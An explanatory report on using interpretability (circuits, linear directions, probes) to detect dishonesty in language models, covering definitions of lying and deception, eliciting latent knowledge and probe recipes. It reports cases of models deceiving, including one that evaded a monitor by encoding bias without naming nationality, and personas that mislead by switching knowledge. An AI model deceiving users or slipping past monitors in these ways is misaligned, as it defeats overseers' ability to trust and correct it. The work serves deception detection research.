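# Finding circuits for honesty in language models from linear feature directions

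## What are features and circuits, and why look for honesty inside a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers it computes as it runs. A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the model's billions of numerical weights, so even the developers mostly cannot say why it gave one answer and not another. Some researchers want to use interpretability to study honesty by finding out whether a model that asserts something also represents it as true, and which parts of the model determine what it asserts.

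Researchers look inside a model because a lie and an honest answer can use the same words. Suppose a model outputs "This program is safe to run." It may have correctly computed that the program is safe, made a mistake, or computed that the program is dangerous and output the opposite. Developers do ask follow-up questions and set traps, but in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence when developers are looking for deceit. He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but isn't a reliable way to find out.

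If the three cases differ anywhere, they differ in the computation, and describing that difference takes some vocabulary.

### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back.

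The components that add to the stream are attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then copies some of the information from the stream at those tokens in proportion to the weights. MLPs work on one token at a time, passing its vector through a wide row of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

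At any point, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. Finding circuits is possible because researchers can split this sum into its terms and examine what a single head added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a head typically works in only 64 or 128, so different heads can write to different parts of the stream without changing each other's contributions. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

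### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, a paper from November 2026, gives a compact version. At a given layer, the activation *h* (the vector in the stream at one token) is roughly

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

where *b* is a constant, each *v* is a direction of length one that stands for some interpretable concept, and each α is the strength of that concept at that token. To read the strength of one concept, *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) projects the activation onto its direction, α̂ = (h − b) · v. If one of these directions stood for "the statement I am making is false", a lie detector would need a single multiplication of vectors.

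The best-known early evidence that networks represent features as directions came from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that because most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, which it could not do if the feature were stored nonlinearly. They also expect linear representations to help a network generalize to new cases.

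*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, that some are. Counterexamples refute the strong form. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some represent numbers along a spiral. The weak form survives, but largely because it is unclear what could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim that a feature is linear to specify the model, layer, feature and data. They describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which the result depended on how the feature was defined. Simple linear classifiers, run on the activations of a network that had learned to predict Othello moves, were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my piece" from "your piece". The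 network represented the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers had first thought of. Similarly, a search for "honesty" may find nothing because the model represents it in different terms.

More importantly for this report, Lee and colleagues point out that a model doesn't necessarily use a concept to produce its output just because the concept can be read from its activations. For example, a direction could perfectly separate lies from honest answers but play no part in producing the lies.

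### Superposition

A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these extra directions to store many more features than they have dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a very small network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained it to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network can fit in more features when they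 are rare because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far such results carry over to full-sized models.

The price is interference. When directions are not quite perpendicular, projecting onto one of them picks up a little of the others:

α̂ᵢ = αᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ αⱼ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

If the directions for "lying" and "fiction" overlap by 0.1, and "fiction" has strength 8 during a story, the reading for "lying" will be 0.8 even if nobody is lying. In the pentagon, neighbouring features overlap by about 0.31, and the network filters out this interference by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero. A researcher who reads only the projection doesn't apply this filter.

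### Three ways to intervene

Reading information from a direction does not show that the model uses it, so researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and Amodei recalls that the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. *Ablation* sets a component or direction to zero, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, to see what fails without it. *Activation patching* runs the model on two inputs, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. If copying one attention head's output from an honest run into a dishonest one makes the model tell the truth, that head's output carried information that affects whether the model lies.

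### What a circuit is

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a specified computation. The parts may be features or whole components such as attention heads. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who did much to start the field, gives an example made of features: a car detector in an image model responds when a window detector and a wheel detector find a window above a wheel. The circuit that people still cite as the standard example of success is made of attention heads.

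*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56. To solve the task, it is enough to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The attention heads carry out roughly these steps.

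1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream where the repeated name stood. *Induction heads*, working together with *previous token heads*, supply the same information by another route.
2. At the final word "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pick up that information and write a signal that steers the next group's attention away from "John".
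3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

Two more groups bring the total to 26 heads in seven groups. *Negative name mover heads* make the right answer less likely, perhaps because lower confidence reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. *Backup name mover heads* normally do little, but take over when the name mover heads are removed.

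Wang and colleagues found all this by working backwards from the output, patching one route at a time. They tested each group's proposed role separately. For the name movers, they simulated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Then they tested the circuit as a whole. They ablated everything outside it by substituting average activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit gap. They also checked whether the circuit and the model still behaved alike when the same heads were removed from both. Their logit gaps stayed close when heads were removed at random or a whole group at a time. But an automated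 search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal made the two gaps differ by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the full model's original gap, so the circuit leaves out something the model can use.

Knocking out every name mover at once reduced the logit gap by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. If lying has backups too, a researcher could find and remove the heads that produce a lie, and the model could still lie almost as well as before.

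The result is also small compared with what people want from it. The task has a one-token answer and a one-line rule, the model dates from 2019, and the analysis did not cover the MLPs, even though the model cannot do the task when all the later MLPs are removed. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the cases GPT-2 small gets wrong. The model fails about a fifth of the time when it has to produce the right name, not just rank it above the other name.

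### Why the middle layers

Work on honesty directions concentrates on a model's middle layers. Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model, using activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for this choice. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layers, so the work takes less compute. Using the stream should also help with features that are spread over several layers, because the stream adds the layers' outputs together. Finally, the middle seemed likely to hold interesting, abstract features. This last reason was a guess, but a reasonable one, because early layers are close to the input words and late layers mainly determine the next word.

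Other evidence supports the guess. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Agarwal, Navani and Barez, whose results Lee and colleagues report, worked with a 28-layer model and a list of properties that included truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Reading and steering these properties both worked best at layer 15. The internal vectors for different languages are also most alike in the middle layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) derives this pattern from the assumption that the data has a hidden hierarchy, with meaning at the top and the peculiarities of each language at the bottom.

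Nobody has a good explanation for why *linear* structure in particular should be clearest in the middle layers. The theorems that predict linear structure apply to the last layer, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The layer with the most abstract content may also be among the most crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the residual stream carries the output of about 100 neurons from earlier layers for each of its dimensions, and they expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

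A circuit runs through many layers, so a single layer shows only part of it. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the name mover heads they control are in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero). Features and circuits are connected because heads communicate through directions. *Talking Heads*, which analyses a mechanism for suppressing items in a context, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them. A direction found in the middle layers is therefore a plausible place to start tracing a circuit, backwards to the components that write it and forwards to those that read it.

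### What people hope to get

*Toy Models of Superposition* contains the most ambitious version of the hope. Elhage and colleagues want confidence that a model will never do certain things, and their first example is to "deliberately deceive". They think the most promising tool would be a complete list of the model's features, because one could then make statements about all of them and begin to show that some kinds of circuit do not exist. Superposition makes this list hard to produce. If each feature had its own neuron, listing the neurons would list the features. If the feature directions were all at right angles, one could find them one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next. But in superposition the directions overlap, so subtracting one damages others.

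They caution that even a complete list of features would not show that a model has no feature for deception, because any model that represents the world has to represent deception, for example to follow a detective story. The claim would instead have to be that the deception features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". When Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, they similarly warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. So even with a complete list of features, researchers would still need to study the circuits.

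Olah calls being able to say "the model will never deliberately do X" a "spiritual North Star", and says the field is nowhere near it. Amodei wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive. He would bet strongly on interpretability getting there within five to ten years, and says Anthropic's goal is to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A complete list of features looks remote by his figures. Anthropic had found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may hold a billion or more, which would make the list about 3% complete.

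These hopes run together three aims that differ a great deal in difficulty.

**Detecting a lie** requires a measurement of the model's activations that is higher when the model lies than when it doesn't, including on kinds of text that weren't used to build the detector. The measurement can pick up any reliable side effect of lying, even one that the model doesn't use.

**Locating what produces the lie.** Correlation is no longer enough for this step. Researchers have to identify particular heads, MLPs or features and show by intervening that changing them changes whether the model lies, without damaging its knowledge of the facts or its ability to write a sentence. Wang and colleagues largely achieved the equivalent for indirect object identification.

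**Showing that nothing else can produce one** requires a claim about every part of the model and every input it might receive. Wang and colleagues did not establish this even for their one-line rule in a tiny model, as the search for damaging sets of heads showed. Olah describes the worry that a feature that activates very rarely, along a direction nobody has examined, could make the model behave in a totally different way.

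The aims also call for different methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. One starts with a concept and looks for the parts of the model that correspond to it, and the other starts with the parts and works out what each one does. Starting with a concept suits detection and can provide a first lead for locating, but it cannot achieve the third aim, because a search for honesty only finds things that resemble what the searcher already had in mind. Amodei's brain scan, which is meant to have a high probability of finding problems but no guarantee, would need very good detection and perhaps some locating. Only the proposal in *Toy Models* needs the third aim.

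## What would a circuit for honesty have to compute?

Wang and colleagues could look for a circuit because they knew what it had to compute. The rule for identifying indirect objects can be stated in one line, and anyone can tell the right answer from the prompt. Researchers have no such rule for honesty. They use the word for several properties, and the computation they should look for depends on which one they mean.

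### Honesty, lying and deception

A statement is *true* if it matches the world. Roughly, a model *believes* a statement if it represents the statement as true. An assertion is *honest* if the model believes it, and a *lie* if the model represents it as false. *Deception* means causing or trying to cause a false belief in someone, which a speaker can do without lying.

Suppose a model sells used cars, and its context includes a report that one car has worn brakes. A buyer asks whether that car's brakes are all right.

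| What the model says | True? | Believed? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, they're worn." | Yes | Yes | An honest, true answer |
| "No, they're worn." (A mechanic replaced them this morning, after the report.) | No | Yes | An honest mistake |
| "They're fine." (The same mechanic has been, but the model doesn't know.) | Yes | No | A lie that happens to be true |
| "They're fine." | No | No | An ordinary lie |
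| "The car passed its inspection last year." | Yes | Yes | Deception by a misleading truth |
| It praises the engine and never mentions the brakes. | Yes | Yes | Deception by omission |
| "I can't discuss the report." | Yes | Yes | Keeping a secret without lying |
| "I have no information about the brakes." | No | No | Keeping a secret by lying |
| "You're right, they're great!" (The buyer has just praised them.) | No | Unclear | Sycophancy |

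Papers do not agree on the words. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, call an output "dishonest" if it is inconsistent with the model's internal belief, and reserve "lying" for asserting something factually incorrect, which would make an honest mistake a lie. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, measure lying as the probability of a wrong answer when the model has been given a reason to lie:

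P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

This measure is sensible because it is applied to questions the model can otherwise answer, but it still counts a model as dishonest when the prompt has merely confused it.

A circuit that compares assertions with beliefs could miss misleading truths and omissions, because every assertion can pass the comparison. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds its examples of deception largely from such cases. Its personas include a "spin doctor", who puts favourable facts first and omits damaging ones, and a "plausible denier", who gives half-disclosures that would be easy to defend afterwards.

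Omissions are also hard to label. Every reply leaves out most of what could be said, so the labeler has to decide what the listener needed to know. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compare fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but they began with fabrications alone because the full truth behind the other two is often inaccessible.

Sycophancy could have several causes inside the model. The buyer's praise may have changed what the model believes about the brakes. The model may still represent them as worn but agree anyway, which is a lie. Or it may never have formed a belief about the brakes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, leave sycophancy out of their target because developers can measure it from behaviour and train against it. They care about *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically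 tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome, because a model that does this might also subvert the measurements. This is a good reason to worry more about strategic deception, but it doesn't settle whether sycophancy and strategic deception share any circuitry.

### The parts of a lie

When the model tells the buyer that the brakes are fine, up to four things may be going on inside it:

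1. It represents the true answer, that the brakes are worn.
2. It represents a reason to mislead, such as an instruction or the prospect of a sale.
3. It chooses to mislead, so that the reason and not the true answer determines what it asserts.
4. It produces a plausible falsehood. "They're fine" will work on a buyer, and "they're made of cheese" won't.

Separate mechanisms could carry out each of these. Huan and colleagues found some evidence for this in a small Llama model that they told to lie about facts such as the capital of Australia. At the tokens just before the reply, the model picks up the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. Candidate lies such as "Sydney" appear in the intermediate layers before the reply begins. But this is the easiest kind of lie to separate into component mechanisms, because the prompt explicitly tells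 the model to lie.

No single part of this computation is an obvious candidate for "the honesty circuit." Honest and lying models both need to represent the true answer, and ablating that representation would stop the model from lying about the brakes by making it ignorant of them. Representations of reasons to mislead, like the deception features that Elhage and colleagues discuss, belong in any model that represents the world, including one that warns buyers about dishonest sellers. These reasons also have little in common. The machinery for producing plausible falsehoods presumably also writes fiction and the wrong options in a quiz. Removing it would make the model worse at lying without making it honest.

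The remaining candidate, and the best one, is the choice of whether to mislead, though some deceptive models may not make such a choice. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues think a model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably like the dog. Such a model could give Alice wrong answers without first choosing whether to mislead her.

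To tell the dog from the poker player, you have to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Models can be much harder to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss one that learned, through reinforcement learning on deliberately biased data, to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more critically. It never mentioned nationality, so it got past a monitor that penalised explicit mentions. The model may have planned to fool the monitor or just picked up a reflex for harsher adjectives. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, but say that only further investigation could tell.

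Honesty may also have no circuit of its own. If nothing interferes, the model would recall the answer and output it, using the same circuits it uses to answer any question. Dishonesty would then have circuits, and the model would be honest when they were absent or inactive. Huan and colleagues found that the model does preparatory computation at the tokens before its reply when it lies but not when it tells the truth, which is consistent with this view for one kind of lie.

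### Why one token is not enough

The indirect-object sentences all have the same structure, with the names in predictable places and a single token that shows whether the model answered correctly. Golechha and Dao call this *token alignment* and say it lets researchers score the model on the first token it generates, use the difference between two logits as a metric, average activations across many prompts, ablate a particular position, and construct pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail being studied. Most of the circuit methods in the previous section depend on at least one of these.

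Honesty usually isn't tied to a particular token. In Golechha and Dao's example, a user who cheated on an exam asks whether to confess. The reply begins "Yes, you should confess", but then tells the user to confess to having got the answers right through hard work. A measure based on the first token would score this reply as honest, because the dishonesty comes a dozen words later. In another reply, it would come at a different position.

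The example also shows how easy it is to confuse advising dishonesty with being dishonest. The model is advising the user to lie, but a model could give that advice sincerely. By Golechha and Dao's own definition, the reply is dishonest only if it conflicts with what the model believes, and we can't tell that from the words alone.

One option is to write prompts that force a one-token answer, such as true-or-false questions. Golechha and Dao object that this may change the thing under study from "honesty" to "honesty in a specific context". Studying whole replies token by token is infeasible, because a model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V*ᴺ possible replies of length *N*. With 32,000 tokens, that is about 10⁹⁰ replies of just 20 tokens. Golechha and Dao propose studying directions instead, since one direction might represent dishonesty wherever it occurs in a reply.

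But a direction needs labelled examples, or at least some way of checking it, and honesty is also harder to label than indirect objects because the right label isn't in the text. Liars' Bench is a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models with public weights. One of its datasets asks models whether they know the answers to hazardous questions. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Llama model in that dataset gave the exact reply "I do not know the answer." 190 times. The benchmark labels 78 of those replies as lies and 112 as honest, which required somebody to decide what the model knew.

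### What does a model believe?

Liars' Bench treats a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. By this standard, a model lies if it answers a question correctly in an ordinary conversation and later denies knowing the answer.

This definition is practical, and asking a model what it believes does seem informative when it has no reason to mislead. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers models' beliefs from many responses, then checks how much of this information a single question can recover. For the best models, one stated probability accounts for over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference. Weaker models summarise their beliefs much less well, and their beliefs are less coherently related to their actions.

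The trouble is that the definition assumes the belief survives the change of context. Smith and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this.

**A prompt can change a model's belief.** Researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. By the Liars' Bench definition, Gemini is lying when it then says it is Qwen. But the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without convincing counter-evidence or something close to a jailbreak. They don't think Gemini was just stubbornly following instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, and neither did more outlandish characters. If they are right, Gemini was honestly mistaken.

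**The model may be acting.** MASK, another honesty benchmark from 2025, casts a model as a secret service agent who guards a facility underneath the White House and has to tell the President whether it is secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him it was, and added stage directions about its posture and gaze. It may have been playing a part, and an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked who would write such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that asking whether a scene is realistic may itself prompt the model to doubt it, which weakens this evidence.

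**A false answer may not be meant to deceive.** In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's goal. It seems to have been refusing in the only format the prompt allowed. The dataset's prompts are now milder.

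One fallback is to ignore intent and look only for *known falsehoods*, where the model believes X and asserts not-X. Smith and colleagues see advantages in this because known falsehoods are much easier to elicit than strategic deception. This approach would miss misleading truths, but follow-up questions might force the model either to correct the false impression or to lie outright. It still depends on what the model believes, so the same problems return. The most important case, a model that keeps up a lie in some context, is also the hardest to label, because asking the model again in that context won't reveal what it believes.

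This stems from a disagreement about what beliefs are. Smith and colleagues take the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a belief to the extent that you can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. This works fairly well with animals, because we know roughly what they want and can work out from their actions what they believe. With language models we know neither the goals nor the beliefs, and in a plain conversation the model takes no actions other than talking. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, whose actions might contradict their words. On this view, a model could have a belief without any internal representation of it, so a researcher searching the activations might find no direction for a belief the model really has.

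Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, agree that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. They recommend looking for one anyway, because a model's behaviour is poor evidence of what it believes and researchers have excellent access to its internals. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling a representation belief-like.

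*Accuracy* means that what researchers read from the representation is mostly right on questions the model ought to know. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because researchers can test it only on settled, uncontroversial facts, for which "true", "easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners" would all give the same labels.

*Coherence* means that the readings are consistent across sentences related by logic or meaning. If a model is read as believing that Paris is in France, it should also be read as disbelieving that Paris is not in France. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that was over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but its accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences.

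*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading works for cities, numbers and job candidates. Without it, a researcher can't trust a reading on a subject where nobody has checked the answers, which is where a lie detector would be most useful.

*Use* means that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start recommending something worse.

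Some evidence suggests that models partly meet these standards. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against them with linear probes. They found strong accuracy in large models and moderate coherence, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Probes trained on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across subjects.

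A model that lies could still have a representation that meets all four standards. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deceptive model also performs better when more of its beliefs are true. So the standards help find the first part of a lie, the true answer, but they don't show what the model does with it.

### Whose belief?

Models can also speak as characters, which makes it unclear whose beliefs count. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives the example of a model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 and denies knowing about DNA. The model has learned about DNA, although Darwin hadn't.

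In a February 2026 post, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic describe a case where this matters for safety. Suppose a model has learned to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers then train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a lying Alice, who knows the results but pretends not to. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case "no persona is ever lying", because Bob doesn't know the results.

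Both models mislead the user. But a researcher who searched for a conflict between what the speaker believes and what the speaker says might find nothing in the second model. The deception would lie in the switch from Alice to Bob, which could be a simple mechanism that doesn't represent falsehood.

A probe could still help if the model's activations represent Alice's knowledge while Bob is talking. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) sets out two hypotheses about this. If knowledge is *context-independent*, the truth remains readable from the activations even when an untruthful persona is producing the output. If it is *context-dependent*, the model represents each persona's knowledge only when that persona is present, so the activations would contain no true answer to compare with Bob's denial.

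Behaviour can also help identify characters who lie. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a hypothetical malicious user who prompts a model to sell overpriced cars to gullible buyers. A model that is making things up will give widely varying answers when someone regenerates the reply. A model playing a deceiver has to adapt its story to what each buyer knows, so an investigator could pose as two buyers who know different things and compare the stories. This would test for deception but not show whether the deceiver is the model or the character.

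### What the model knows and what a human would believe

Even if belief were well defined, a human's label might pick out the wrong thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the standard statement of this problem. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, with a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The predictor must in some sense have information about the tampering, or it couldn't forecast the picture.

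The developers therefore add a *reporter*, trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal computations. They train it on easy cases, where humans can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard cases. Two quite different reporters would do well in this training.

- The **direct translator** reads off what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at every position in space, for example, and the translator would find the position with the diamond in it and report whether that lies inside the vault.
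- The **human simulator** takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a human who saw them would believe.

In the easy cases, humans believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training loss. But if a robber tampers with the camera too cleverly for anyone to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it's still there. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better than the translator does.

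Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't reward correct answers about it. They can reward only answers they can check, and an agent that predicts how they would judge its answers also earns those rewards. The theorem allows that training may often produce honest agents, and it doesn't cover strategies that look inside the model.

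That last gap is an argument for interpretability, but not yet for probes. A direction fitted to human labels has the same problem as the reporter, because it may represent "a human would call this true", or a variant such as "believed by most Westerners", instead of truth. A circuit could help distinguish the translator from the simulator, since they compute their answers differently. If researchers could alter the predictor's representation of the tampering without changing the predicted video, the translator's answer should change and the simulator's should stay the same. They would first have to find that representation in a case where no human can tell that tampering has occurred.

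### One circuit cannot prove non-deception

Finding a circuit that produces honest answers, or one that produces lies, is an existence claim: on these inputs, this part of the model does this. Saying that a model is not deceptive is a claim of another type:

for every input *x* and every route *r* through the model, *r* does not lead the model to deceive on *x*.

Finding honest circuits can't prove the general claim that a model is honest, because a single counterexample would refute it. Even a million honest answers would not rule out the rarely active feature that Olah worries about. Removing a lying circuit doesn't do much to support the claim either, because other components could take over its role. Removing the name mover heads barely hurt GPT-2 small because backup heads took over in this way.

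The inference would be safer if all deception had to use a common component that researchers could monitor, but Smith and colleagues see no guarantee of this. In the extreme case, a model could be a huge lookup table of stored replies, some of them deceptive, with nothing to distinguish the lies from the rest. A chess program is a more realistic comparison. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having a feature for them, because each one emerges separately from its search through possible moves. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler, reflexive kinds of deception to have their own specialized mechanisms.

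Elaborate scheming is more promising because it requires more computation. In 2025, Smith and colleagues noted that models struggled to carry out complicated deceptions without first writing out their plans, which gave monitors one place to look. They also expected that more capable models might not need to write out their plans. Researchers could base a universal claim on such a bottleneck only if they showed that deception is impossible without it. Even the representation of the true answer may not qualify, since a model that switches from Alice to Bob might mislead the user without it.

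## How is a direction for honesty found, and what does it track?

To find a direction for honesty, researchers run a model on text where it is honest and text where it isn't, record the residual stream at one layer (usually averaging over the tokens of the reply), and look for a direction along which the two sets of activations differ. Projecting a new reply's activation onto that direction gives the reply a score. Researchers call a simple classifier of this kind a *probe*. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the text is hard because the honest and dishonest examples always differ in other ways too, and the direction will reflect whatever differs between them.

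### Three recipes

*Difference of means* subtracts the average honest activation from the average dishonest one, and scores a reply by how far its activation *h* lies along the result:

d = μ(lie) − μ(honest),  score = h · d / ‖d‖

*The first principal component* comes from representation engineering, a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. They put the same statement after two instructions, one to be honest and one to be untruthful. Each pair *i* gives a difference between two activations, δᵢ = hᵢ(untruthful) − hᵢ(honest). In its simplest form, the recipe takes the direction of length one along which these differences are largest overall:

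v = the unit vector that maximises Σᵢ (δᵢ · v)²

This fixes a line but not which end of it means "honest", so researchers need some labels to set the sign.

*Logistic regression* fits a weight for every number in the activation, plus a constant, to predict the label:

P(lie | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In logistic regression, the weights *w* are the direction. Logistic regression can reduce the weight on a noisy dimension, which difference of means can't. But an activation has thousands of dimensions, often more than there are training examples, so many different directions separate the training data perfectly. Which one the fitting procedure returns may depend on factors unrelated to lying.

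Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that, when using instruction pairs, researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply. If the reply is "The blue whale is the largest mammal", the model hasn't yet said anything true or false at "The blue whale is the", and the words so far are the same under both instructions. Only the instruction and its effect on the model differ. Natarajan and colleagues take the resulting direction to represent an intention to deceive, but it could also represent the instruction itself.

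Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but scores honest answers above lies.

### From truth to strategic deception

The first directions tracked whether a statement was true rather than whether the model was being honest. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues (2023) did this without labels by looking for a direction on which a statement and its negation have opposite values. Li and colleagues (2023) shifted the activations of a small number of attention heads along truthful directions while the model was answering, which made its answers substantially more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of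 questions that invite common misconceptions. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that the activations for true and false statements about simple subjects, such as the locations of cities, separate along a line, and they used difference of means to identify it.

These directions often failed on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, in which one direction tracks truth in general and the other also depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation is

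h = b + τt + τpq

with *t* and *q* at right angles. In a training set of affirmative statements *p* is always 1, so true and false differ along t + q. Projecting a negated statement onto that direction gives τ(‖t‖² − ‖q‖²), apart from a constant. If *q* is longer than *t*, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels *q* and leaves *t*.

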